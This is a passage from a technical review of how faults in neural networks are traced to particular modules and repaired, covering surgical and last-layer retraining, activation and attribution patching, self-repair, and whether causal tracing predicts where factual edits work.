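| Part retrained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
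| All | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the damaged part always worked, and retraining a different part usually failed badly. The exception was damage to the last layer, which retraining block 3 repaired just as well, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the retrained module was the faulty one. Local repair beat full retraining by more than a point only when block 1 was damaged.

### When several things change at once

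*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test of whether the kind of shift predicts the right module to retrain. It covers five robot controllers with 93 million to seven billion weights, each with separate parts for processing images, processing instructions and choosing movements. The researchers retrained each part alone and measured how far its weights moved, relative to their original size. Changes in lighting and colour mostly affected the image part, and reworded instructions mostly affected the language part. Unfamiliar objects affected both the image part and the part that chooses movements. For each kind of shift, the most affected part was the same in all five controllers, and again on a second set of tasks.

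Weight movement is an imperfect measure, because the weights in a large part of the network may change a lot to compensate for errors elsewhere. Still, the pattern broadly agrees with what Lee and colleagues found in image classifiers.

Retraining only one part worked poorly when all the changes occurred together. Syed and colleagues compared several LoRA methods with about the same number of trainable weights. In the largest controller, putting all those weights in the most affected part gave a success rate of 56.1%. Spreading them evenly gave 62.4%, and dividing them according to each part's estimated need gave 73.4%, close to the 74.6% from full fine-tuning. Several simultaneous changes leave more than one part unsuited to the task, so retraining only one can't be enough.

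On a real robot arm, allocating trained weights to layers by estimated need came closest to matching full fine-tuning when only the wording of instructions had changed. The robot succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts with this method and 22 with full fine-tuning, although the method trained only 0.04% as many weights. When clutter hid the target object, the estimated need was spread over many layers, and the robot succeeded 16 times with the method and 19 times with full fine-tuning.

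A module can also be too limited to make the correction. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) covers networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. One method trained only 0.05% of the weights, those in the output head and in the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal numbers. It did worse than training a new network from scratch in three of four settings and about equally well in the fourth, with an error of 0.0602 compared with 0.0605.

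A different method froze all the original weights and added new convolutional modules with 5% as many parameters. On one of the targets, its error was 0.0412, compared with 0.0387 for full fine-tuning, so freezing the original weights was not the main problem.

### Choosing layers from their gradients

Trying every block takes as many training runs as there are blocks. Lee and colleagues looked for a cheaper guide and had the most success with the relative gradient norm:

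$$\text{RGN} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{\lVert \theta \rVert}$$

For each set of weights $\theta$ in a layer, the method divides the size of the gradient $g$ by the size of the weights. A high value means fitting the repair data would take a large change relative to the current weights. After every pass through the data, the method rescales the values to between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's step size by the result. Layers with low values hardly change, but the method doesn't choose a single block and freeze the rest.

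It beat full fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets and tied on Waterbirds and CelebA. On CIFAR-Flip it reached 87.7%, compared with 93.8% from training only the last layer. On the classifiers with added noise, it gave the damaged block the largest steps and matched or slightly beat retraining that block alone.

A stricter test of a similar method for choosing layers was less encouraging. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) ranked the seven groups of layers in a small classifier by their gradient norm on images the classifier got wrong, without dividing by the size of the weights. Retraining the three groups with the largest gradients reduced errors from 453 to 446. An earlier version of the paper had presented such gains as evidence that the gradients identified the right layers. For the new version, the author retrained each of the 35 possible sets of three groups, and the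 chosen set ranked 11th. The best set removed 18 errors and the worst added 20.

The gradients did contain some information. Sets that included the highest-ranked group removed 6.2 errors on average, while the others added 1.4. The most harmful sets consisted mainly of low-ranked groups. Besides using a different formula, this test differs from Lee and colleagues' because the classifier was already 95.5% accurate and its remaining errors didn't come from a single known change, so there may have been no right module to find.

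### Retraining the classifier for rare classes

Before the term "surgical fine-tuning" existed, researchers had found two problems that they could largely correct in the final layer. One is poor accuracy on rare classes. Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, studied this with ImageNet-LT, a set of photographs whose 1,000 classes each have between five and 1,280 training images. Its test set has the same number of images for every class.

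An image classifier's final layer, often itself called the classifier, has a weight vector $w_j$ for each class $j$. The score for class $j$ is mainly the product $w_j \cdot h$, where $h$ is the vector of features that the earlier layers produce. Longer weight vectors tend to produce larger scores, and Kang and colleagues found that ordinary training gave the common classes longer vectors.

Researchers trained the network on the original, imbalanced data, then retrained different parts of it, sampling every class with equal probability. Classes counted as common if they had more than 100 training images and as rare if they had fewer than 20.

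| Part retrained | Common | Medium | Rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | 37.5 | 7.7 | 44.4 |
| Whole network | 55.4 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 46.3 |
| Whole network, smaller steps | 61.9 | 45.6 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Last block and classifier | 61.4 | 45.8 | 24.5 | 48.9 |
| Classifier only | 61.5 | 46.2 | 27.0 | 49.5 |

Retraining the classifier alone gave the best overall score but lowered accuracy on common classes by 4.4 points. Dividing each weight vector by a power of its length, without any retraining, did almost as well, with an overall accuracy of 49.4%. The features for rare classes were evidently good enough already, and much of the fault lay in the lengths of the vectors.

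Retraining only the classifier still helps when the original training already compensates for class frequency. In *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) started from networks trained with a loss designed to do this. Retraining the classifier alone raised accuracy on rare classes in all eight settings, by 4.5 to 14.0 points on average.

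Accuracy on common classes sometimes fell sharply. On ImageNet-LT, it fell by 9.1 points while accuracy on rare classes rose by 6.9, and overall accuracy fell from 51.0% to 49.4%. On Places-LT, a set of scene photographs, accuracy on common classes fell by 10.6 points, but overall accuracy rose slightly. Whether either result counts as a repair depends on how much the rare classes matter.

Both approaches have limits with large pretrained models. *LIFT+* (2025) reports that fully fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, improved performance on common classes but distorted the features of rare ones, and overall accuracy was lower than when only the classifier was trained. But training only the classifier limited performance on common classes, because the frozen features of different classes were too similar for a new final layer to separate well.

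### Retraining the last layer against spurious correlations

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Only 240 of the 4,795 training images break the pattern. A network can therefore score well by using the background, but it will fail on the exceptions.

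Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks that rely on the background to classify birds often learn to recognise the bird as well. They trained one on images in which the background always matched the type of bird. On ordinary test images, its accuracy was 38.4% for the combination of bird and background it handled worst. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, this rose to 94%. The final layer had received information about the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

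Their repair, deep feature reweighting, freezes everything except the final layer and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers from every group. They tested it on two image datasets and two text datasets:

| Dataset | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
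| CivilComments | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The average falls because it weights each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut mostly works. A leading method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group scored 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same four datasets. Retraining the last layer did better on two and worse on two, and needed group labels for far fewer examples.

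Retraining only the last layer was much less effective against texture bias, the tendency of image classifiers to recognise objects by surface pattern instead of shape. When texture and shape conflicted, a standard network classified images by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining that layer on images without their normal textures raised this to 34.0%. A network trained from scratch on those images reached 81.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.3%, compared with 65.1% for the repaired network.

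### When the last layer receives mixed features

Later research has examined whether the right information reaches the last layer in a usable form. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) reports that real and spurious features end up in separate groups of neurons in small two-layer networks. A new final layer could then strengthen the group for real features and weaken the group for spurious ones.

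Larger image classifiers are a less clear-cut case. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) point to global average pooling, a step just before the last layer in many convolutional networks. Each channel produces a grid of numbers, one for each region of the image, and pooling replaces the grid with its average. Suppose a channel responds equally to webbed feet and to waves. An image with only webbed feet and an image with only waves then give the same average, so the last layer can't use that channel to tell them apart, even though the responses were in different places on the grid.

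To measure the problem, Chew and Wang used images that combine a photograph, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit that correlates with it. They replaced each half separately and recorded how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total effect in the original network and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. Also retraining the last convolutional layer raised this share only to 85.7%. When they replaced pooling with a small attention module and trained it together with the last layer, the share rose to 95.2%, almost the same as in a network trained on data without the correlation.

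On six datasets, the added module improved accuracy on the minority groups by 1.2 to 4.0 points over last-layer retraining. It made little difference when the spurious feature was the colour of the digit to be recognised, because the colour and shape occupy the same place in the image.

The network may lose some information before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, report better worst-group accuracy from a classifier that uses features from all layers. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that last-layer retraining could help the worst group but left the network susceptible to spurious correlations.

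### Why the repair data need better balance

Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the repair data were as unbalanced as the original training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the original and repair data. Retraining gave a clear improvement only when the repair data were better balanced than the original data. When they were less balanced, retraining reduced performance on the worst-performing group.

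Hill and colleagues concluded that the earlier gains came mostly from hidden improvements in balance. One earlier method, for instance, gave more weight to examples the network got wrong, which often belong to minority groups. They also found that training a whole network on balanced data from the start worked about as well as retraining only the last layer on data with the same balance. The main advantage of local repair is therefore that only a small repair set has to be balanced.

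Even a balanced set can be hard to build. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the smallest group limits the size of all the others. The rarest combination in the Waterbirds training data has 56 images, so a balanced set drawn from that data would have only 224. Kirichenko and colleagues used separate validation images instead, but still had few examples for the number of features. Many different final layers could have fitted those examples, so they added a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero.

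## How is a failure traced to one module?

Lee and colleagues found the best block to retrain by retraining every block and comparing the results. Attribution is meant to identify the responsible module before retraining, usually by changing something inside the network while it runs and checking how the output changes. The methods differ in what they change, so they can identify different modules as the cause of the same failure.

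The small network from the previous section is a good test case because its fault is known. Module A outputs $h_2 = -x_2$ instead of $h_2 = x_2$, so when both inputs are 1, module B calculates $y = h_1 + 2h_2$ as −1 instead of 3.

### Switching a module off

Ablation replaces a module's output with something uninformative, such as zeros, the module's average output, or its output on an unrelated input. Researchers then compare the result with a normal run on the same original input. If performance falls, the network was relying on the module. To explain a failure, researchers look for the reverse, a wrong answer that becomes right when they ablate a module.

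In the example, setting $h_2$ to zero changes $y$ from −1 to 1. This improves the answer, which correctly suggests that A is faulty, but the answer is still wrong because B needs the correct $h_2$. Ablation can therefore show that a module's output makes the answer worse on a particular input, but not what the module should have produced or whether its own weights caused the error.

### Patching in an output from a good input

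Activation patching uses a more realistic replacement, an output that the module really produced on another input. Researchers choose two inputs that differ in one detail, such that the network succeeds on one and fails on the other. They run the good input and store what each module produces. Then they run the bad input again with one stored output pasted in. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component $n$ as

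$$I(n) = L\big(x \mid n \leftarrow n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

Here $x$ is the input being run, $x'$ is the input that supplies the replacement, and $L$ is a score computed from the network's output.

The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Pasting a good output into a bad run tests whether correcting the signal at that point is enough to restore the right answer, while pasting a bad output into a good run tests whether corrupting the signal there is enough to cause the failure. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of score also matters.

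Each component needs its own run, so testing them all takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model. The method also needs a good input that closely matches the bad one, and such an input may not exist. Module A, for example, goes wrong whenever $x_2$ isn't zero. An input with $x_2 = 0$ gives a right answer, but pasting its $h_2$ into the failing run only has the same effect as ablation.

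### Comparing two versions of a network

If a working version of the network exists, researchers can run both versions on the same input and paste outputs from one into the other. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used this method to explain why two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were better than the original at tracking objects in boxes. The models read which objects were in which of seven boxes, then named the contents of one box. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and the fine-tuned versions 82%.

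The researchers first found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matched Llama-7B's full accuracy on the task when they replaced every other head's output with an average. Some of these heads find the position of the right object, others pass the position along, and a final group, the "Value Fetcher" heads, uses it to retrieve the object's name. Pasting only the fine-tuned models' Value Fetcher outputs into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Pasting in the outputs of the heads that pass the position along also raised accuracy substantially, but by less.

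The Value Fetcher heads' outputs also reflect every improvement earlier in the fine-tuned model, so patching them in doesn't show that fine-tuning mainly improved those heads. Similarly, in the small example network, pasting in B's output from a healthy version corrects $y$, although B was only passing on A's error. Patching finds places where supplying the right signal is enough to correct the output, and these include modules downstream of the fault.

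Grafting copies weights instead of outputs, which can separate the source of an error from its carriers. Copying B's weights from the healthy network changes nothing, because they are the same in both versions, while copying A's weights repairs the fault. In general, with $\gamma$ as a list of ones and zeros that selects weights, the grafted network is

$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \gamma \odot \theta_{\text{tuned}} + (1 - \gamma) \odot \theta_{\text{base}}$$

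The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, so each weight comes from one version or the other.

Ordinary fine-tuning changes nearly every weight slightly, so researchers have to search for the changes that matter. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 13 tasks separately. For each task, they started from the weights that had moved furthest and used gradient descent to adjust the selection. Copying fewer than 8,500 of the fine-tuned weights, 0.01% of the total, into the original model usually recovered at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. This grafted model scored 92.4% on a sentiment task, compared with 92.3% for the fully fine-tuned model, and 84.7% on a question-answering task, compared with 88.0%. Choosing only the weights that had moved furthest worked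 much less well, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance.

The training method also affects whether a small set of weights exists. Panigrahi and colleagues found no good sparse graft after training with AdamW, the variant of gradient descent that Lee and colleagues also tried. Adding a small penalty on weight changes during training made sparse grafts possible again.

Both methods need a working version of the network. Developers usually have one when an update has broken something, but not when the fault was there from the start, as with the loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B.

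### Estimating patches from gradients

To avoid running the network once per component, researchers can estimate every patch at once. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced the method for language models. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient of the score with respect to that output:

$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

The gradient comes from the run on $x$. Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation give an estimate for every component.

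The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with a component's output, and it can be badly wrong when that assumption fails. For example, if a component's output changes from −1 to 3 and the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, that step's output rises from 0 to 3. The gradient at −1 is zero, however, so the estimated effect is zero. Kramár and colleagues found many errors of this kind in attention heads, whose response is nearly flat when they already put almost all their weight on one token.

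They also found that the estimate can miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component raises a score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. Overestimating the reduction by 10% gives 10 − 9.9, or 0.1, so the component ranks much lower. Their improved method recalculates attention exactly and repeats the estimate with different layers' gradients blocked. They also recommend checking the highest-scoring components with real patches, although this catches false alarms more easily than misses.

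Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the estimate's errors on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The error was largest on factual recall, at 42% or more in all five models tested. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate.

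Most of the error came from the way the rest of the network curves in response to the patch. Zhang and Wang add a term for this curvature:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{corrected}} = \hat{I} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the component's output and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score. If the added term is large compared with the original estimate, the estimate is unreliable. For the misranked head in GPT-2, the term was 1.32 times the estimate, and adding it moved the head up to 12th place. In Llama-3.1-8B, on a task of completing a sentence with the right name, the correction reduced the error from 19.8% to 8.4%, and applying it in five smaller steps reduced the error to 3.5%. In the smaller Pythia-410M, a single correction on the same task raised the error from 22% to 47%, but five steps reduced it to 18%.

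A few real patches can also improve the estimates for other components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors of many components have the same sign on a given prompt. They patched a small sample of components, took the median error and shifted the estimates for all the others by that amount. In Gemma-2-9B, this gave 17% to 26% less error than using the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates.

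Gradient estimates may be too crude for some real failures. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies language models that close brackets wrongly, and traces the errors to faulty mechanisms that overshadow sound ones. In early trials, circuits found with gradient estimates did not reproduce the models' behaviour well enough. The researchers used real patching instead, but only on attention heads, to save computing time. They kept every MLP block in the circuit, so the search could not separate one block's contribution from another's.

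### Supplying the right answer by hand

In a system made of separate programs, people can often read and correct what one program passes to the next. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) applied this approach to a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for things in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chooses one. Paid online workers corrected each program's output, the researchers ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and other workers judged the captions for 1,000 images.

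| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected that improving the detector would help most. The test estimates how much the system would gain if one component became nearly perfect and the others stayed the same. This estimate is useful for deciding what to work on, but it doesn't measure how much of the original error each component caused. A better reranker can make up for earlier mistakes as long as one of the top ten captions is acceptable, which was true for about 81% of the images.

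Correcting a component can also make the final result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the language model gave a teddy bear in glasses such a low probability that it produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the detector's verbs slightly reduced the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%. A faulty component can therefore look harmless, or even helpful, because of weaknesses in later components.

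### Comparing each layer with its stored statistics

Some damaged networks contain a record of how they used to behave. Many image networks have batch normalisation layers, which store the mean and variance that each channel had during training. Li and colleagues gave an AI agent damaged networks to diagnose, and it used these stored values as a reference. In its simplest form, the method runs the network on new images and measures how far each layer has departed:

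$$d_\ell = \operatorname{median}_c \, \big| \ln ( m_{\ell c} / s_{\ell c} ) \big|$$

Here $s_{\ell c}$ is the stored variance of channel $c$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_{\ell c}$ is the variance measured on the new images. If the two are equal, the logarithm is zero. If the typical channel's variance has doubled or halved, $d_\ell$ is about 0.69. A fault usually disturbs later layers too, because they receive abnormal inputs. The method therefore flags the first layer whose $d_\ell$ falls outside the range of the layers before it, even if a later layer deviates more.

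The first departure shows roughly where the problem starts, but the weights there may be undamaged. For instance, if software reverses an image's colour channels before the network receives it, an early layer may depart even though no weight has changed. The formula can also miss a fault. Flipping the sign of a layer's weights reverses the sign of its mean output but leaves the variance the same, and the agent found that fault by comparing means. Because the formula takes a median, damage to a few channels may barely change the result for the layer where it occurs.

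The method also needs a reliable reference. Vision transformers, which process images with attention, usually have no such stored statistics. Li and colleagues tested the agent on 12 damaged versions of one, and it classified four as healthy. When they gave it statistics from an undamaged copy, it missed none. A simple automatic test using the same statistics flagged all 12, but also flagged one of three healthy networks. The test correctly located the fault in four of the six networks with a single fault.

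An object detector's stored statistics didn't match its behaviour even when it was healthy, and the agent declared three damaged versions fault-free. A large fault can also hide a small one. When scrambled channels and a single flipped filter occurred together, the agent missed the filter in all nine attempts on the vision transformer and all three on a network that labels every pixel of an image. Two of three attempts on a convolutional classifier with the same pair of faults restored at least 99% of the lost score.

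### When removing a healthy module hides the fault

Ablating a module can correct a wrong answer even when that module is healthy. Suppose a language model chooses between two words, and a positive total score means it picks the right one. One module normally adds 3 to the total, and a healthy attention head subtracts 1.5 to restrain overconfident guesses. The total is 1.5, so the model is right. A fault then reduces the first module's contribution to 1, which makes the total −0.5 and the answer wrong. Removing the healthy head raises the total to 1 and corrects the answer. But the fault remains, and the model has lost a head that it may need for other inputs.

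Some modules in language models suppress words the model would otherwise be likely to produce. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that late MLP blocks often reduce the score of the word the model currently ranks highest. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes attention heads that lower the scores of words the model is about to repeat from earlier in the text. A researcher who looked only for modules whose removal corrects errors might wrongly blame any of these.

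Testing on new cases helps catch results that don't generalise. Liu and colleagues used learned masks to find an error circuit, but switching it off helped far less on rephrased problems. Tests should also check how switching it off affects answers that were already right.

### When later layers compensate

Ablation can make an important module look unimportant. McGrath and colleagues found that after they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer changed its output to make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this self-repair for single attention heads. They started with each head's direct effect, the amount that its output adds to the score of the correct next word without passing through later modules. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest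 of the model has made up the difference:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$$

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between heads and between words that no simple adjustment could correct for it. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

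Possibly 30% of self-repair comes from normalisation just before the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies what remains. This effect can be stronger when a head's output is replaced with zeros than with an output from another text, so the result can depend on the kind of ablation.

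Suppressing heads are another source of compensation. *Copy Suppression* examines a model that has to complete a sentence with the right name. When researchers removed the three main heads that copy the name to the output, two suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation, because they suppressed the name less once there was less of it to suppress.

Compensation happens in undamaged networks too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' additions was about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions and 0 no relation. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer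 adjusted its correction. Removing a layer therefore also changes the correction that follows it, so the resulting score measures the combined effect of both changes.

A large effect from an ablation is better evidence than a small one. If removing a module changes little, the network may not need it, or other modules may have compensated for its loss.

### Counting one effect twice

Scores for single modules don't necessarily add up. Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, a study of which modules carry the gains from fine-tuning, gives the example of a chain in which $u$ feeds $v$ and $v$ feeds the output:

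$$u \rightarrow v \rightarrow z$$

Suppose $v$ copies $u$, the output $z$ copies $v$, and a fault has reduced $u$ from 1 to 0, so that $v$ and $z$ are also 0. Patching $u$ back to 1 restores $v$ and then $z$, which improves the output by 1, so $u$ gets a score of 1. Patching only $v$ also restores $z$, so $v$ gets a score of 1 too. The two scores add up to 2, but patching both improves the output by only 1, because the value patched into $v$ replaces the one it would have copied from $u$.

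Gradient estimates have the same problem. Taken separately, $u$ and $v$ each have a gradient of 1, but when both are patched, the gradient is 0 for $u$ and 1 for $v$. Asiaee therefore uses single scores only to rank the candidates, then patches sets of them to measure their combined effect.

Scores for single modules can also add up to less than their joint effect. If the output is the larger of $u$ and $v$ and both are 1, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so each scores zero, although removing both reduces the output to 0. In Nushi and colleagues' captioning system, the three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the joint gain of 29.1. The gap could be much larger in a network with many layers and a lot of self-repair.

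### Localised, distributed and entangled failures

Some failures may have no single responsible module. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) propose a test for this and check whether it predicts how easy a failure is to repair. They took 677 school mathematics problems and made a harmless change to each, either replacing the characters' names or rewriting numbers, for example "$5" as "5 dollars". They then looked for flips, which are problems a model solved in the original wording but not in the new one.

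For 60 flips per model, they ran the reworded problem and replaced the model's internal vectors, one layer at a time, with those from the original problem. They did this only at the positions where the two texts differed. Separately, they switched off the attention part or the MLP block of each layer. Let $R_{\text{patch}}$, $R_{\text{attn}}$ and $R_{\text{mlp}}$ be the shares of flips that patching, removing attention and removing an MLP block corrected in at least one layer. The categories are:

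- **Localised:** $R_{\text{patch}} > 0.5$
- **Distributed:** $R_{\text{patch}} < 0.1$ and $R_{\text{attn}} > R_{\text{mlp}}$
- **Entangled:** $R_{\text{patch}} < 0.1$ and $R_{\text{mlp}} > R_{\text{attn}}$

Values of $R_{\text{patch}}$ between 0.1 and 0.5 have no category, but none of the three models fell in that range.

Han and colleagues then tried to repair each model. In one method, they fine-tuned a few layers they had identified in the diagnosis (layers 3 to 5 in Llama-3, layers 12, 14 and 27 in Mistral, and layers 0, 2 and 5 in Qwen) and froze the rest. The other method, steering, leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the model's internal vectors as it runs. The fixed vector is the average difference between the internal vectors for the original and reworded problems.

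| Model | Problems flipped | Flips corrected by patching | Category | Flips repaired by tuning layers | Flips repaired by steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | Localised | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | Distributed | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | Entangled | 7.2% | 7.2% |

On Qwen, they also tried rank-one editing, which adds a single simple pattern to the weight matrix of an MLP block. The result was a small net loss of 1.1%, and most of the edited model's answers were malformed.

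The model with localised failures was the easiest to repair. But each category contains only one model, so another difference between the three models could explain the ranking. The evidence for separating distributed from entangled failures is especially weak. In Mistral, removing attention corrected 27 flips and removing an MLP block corrected 21, while in Qwen the counts were 24 and 29. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

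Qwen's score of zero for patching is also surprising. When two texts differ only in a name, restoring the vectors for that name in the earliest layers almost recreates the original problem, which the model had solved, so the patch should often work in any model. Rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars" changes the order of the tokens, so the token positions in the two texts may not have matched. That mismatch, rather than how the models' failures arise, may explain some of the contrast between them.

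Even in Llama-3, patching corrected 72% of the flips tested, while tuning the chosen layers repaired only 11.3%. Han and colleagues didn't tune randomly chosen layers or the whole network for comparison, so it's unclear whether choosing those layers helped. Patching also had an advantage over repair, because it copied information from a run on the problem's original wording, while a repaired model has only the new wording.

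## Does knowing where a failure sits tell you where to train?

Attribution finds modules whose outputs affect a behaviour. These are not necessarily the modules whose weights can be changed to repair it, though researchers often assume they are. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on facts in a language model and found that a fact's apparent location was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit.

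### Causal tracing and factual edits

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that researchers use to find where a model stores a fact. In one example, a model completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. Researchers then run the noisy prompt again, but restore some of the internal vectors from the normal run:

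$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{noise, restored vectors}) - p(\text{true answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

If restoring the vectors in certain layers brings back much of the lost probability, those layers seem to hold the fact. Hase and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP blocks, five neighbouring layers at a time.

To change facts they mainly used ROME, a method that edits the second weight matrix of one MLP block:

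$$W_{\text{new}} = W + u v^{\top}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are vectors, so this is a rank-one edit. For an input $x$ to the matrix, the edit changes the output by $u (v \cdot x)$. A suitable $v$ makes this change large when the prompt is about the chosen subject and small otherwise, and $u$ pushes the model towards the new answer. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because causal tracing pointed to the early layers on average.

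Hase and colleagues took 652 factual prompts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and 28 layers, already completed correctly. For each prompt, they edited one layer at a time to replace the true answer with a false one. They scored each edit by dividing the increase in the false answer's probability by the largest increase possible. If that probability rose from 0.2 to 0.9, the score would be 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.875.

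Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because editing a layer generally worked no better for the facts that tracing had located there. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

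These percentages should be interpreted with care because ROME hardly ever failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Much of the 94.7% may therefore reflect the last layer's poor results, since there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain. Edits to early and middle layers worked well even though tracing placed many facts elsewhere, such as in layers 16 to 20. The researchers found the same lack of connection between tracing results and editing success with other models, datasets, measures of success and editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning.

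The researchers also tried making the editing task more like tracing. In one version, the edit had to make the model give the true answer when noise was added to the subject, which is what restoring the vectors does. The tracing results then had some relation to editing success, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

Overwriting a fact differs from repairing a damaged module, because an edit can succeed by adding a strong signal for the new answer, wherever the old answer comes from. The result is a reason for caution about choosing layers by tracing, but it doesn't show that a fault's location never matters.

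### Why a good place to patch can be a bad place to train

The small network from the earlier sections shows how patching and training can give conflicting results. Module A should pass on $x_1$ and $x_2$ as $h_1$ and $h_2$, and module B calculates $y = h_1 + 2h_2$.

Suppose A deletes $x_2$, so that $h_2$ is always zero. Pasting in B's output from a healthy network corrects $y$ for every input, which suggests repairing B, but training B can't work because B receives the same values for the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 5). The right answers for those inputs differ by 8, so B's average error on the two is at least 4.

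Now suppose A flips the sign of $x_2$ instead, and A gets its inputs from an earlier, healthy module, E. E's output is the same in the healthy and faulty networks, so patching it has no effect. But training E to send $-x_2$ would correct the network completely, because A would flip the sign back. This would cause errors elsewhere only if another module also used E's output.

Asiaee gives a condition under which patching does identify a good place to train. It compares a base model, $f_0$, with a specialist, $f_e$, made by fine-tuning all the base model's weights on one subject. The patched model $P_S$ is the base model with the outputs of a set of modules $S$ replaced by the specialist's outputs on the same input:

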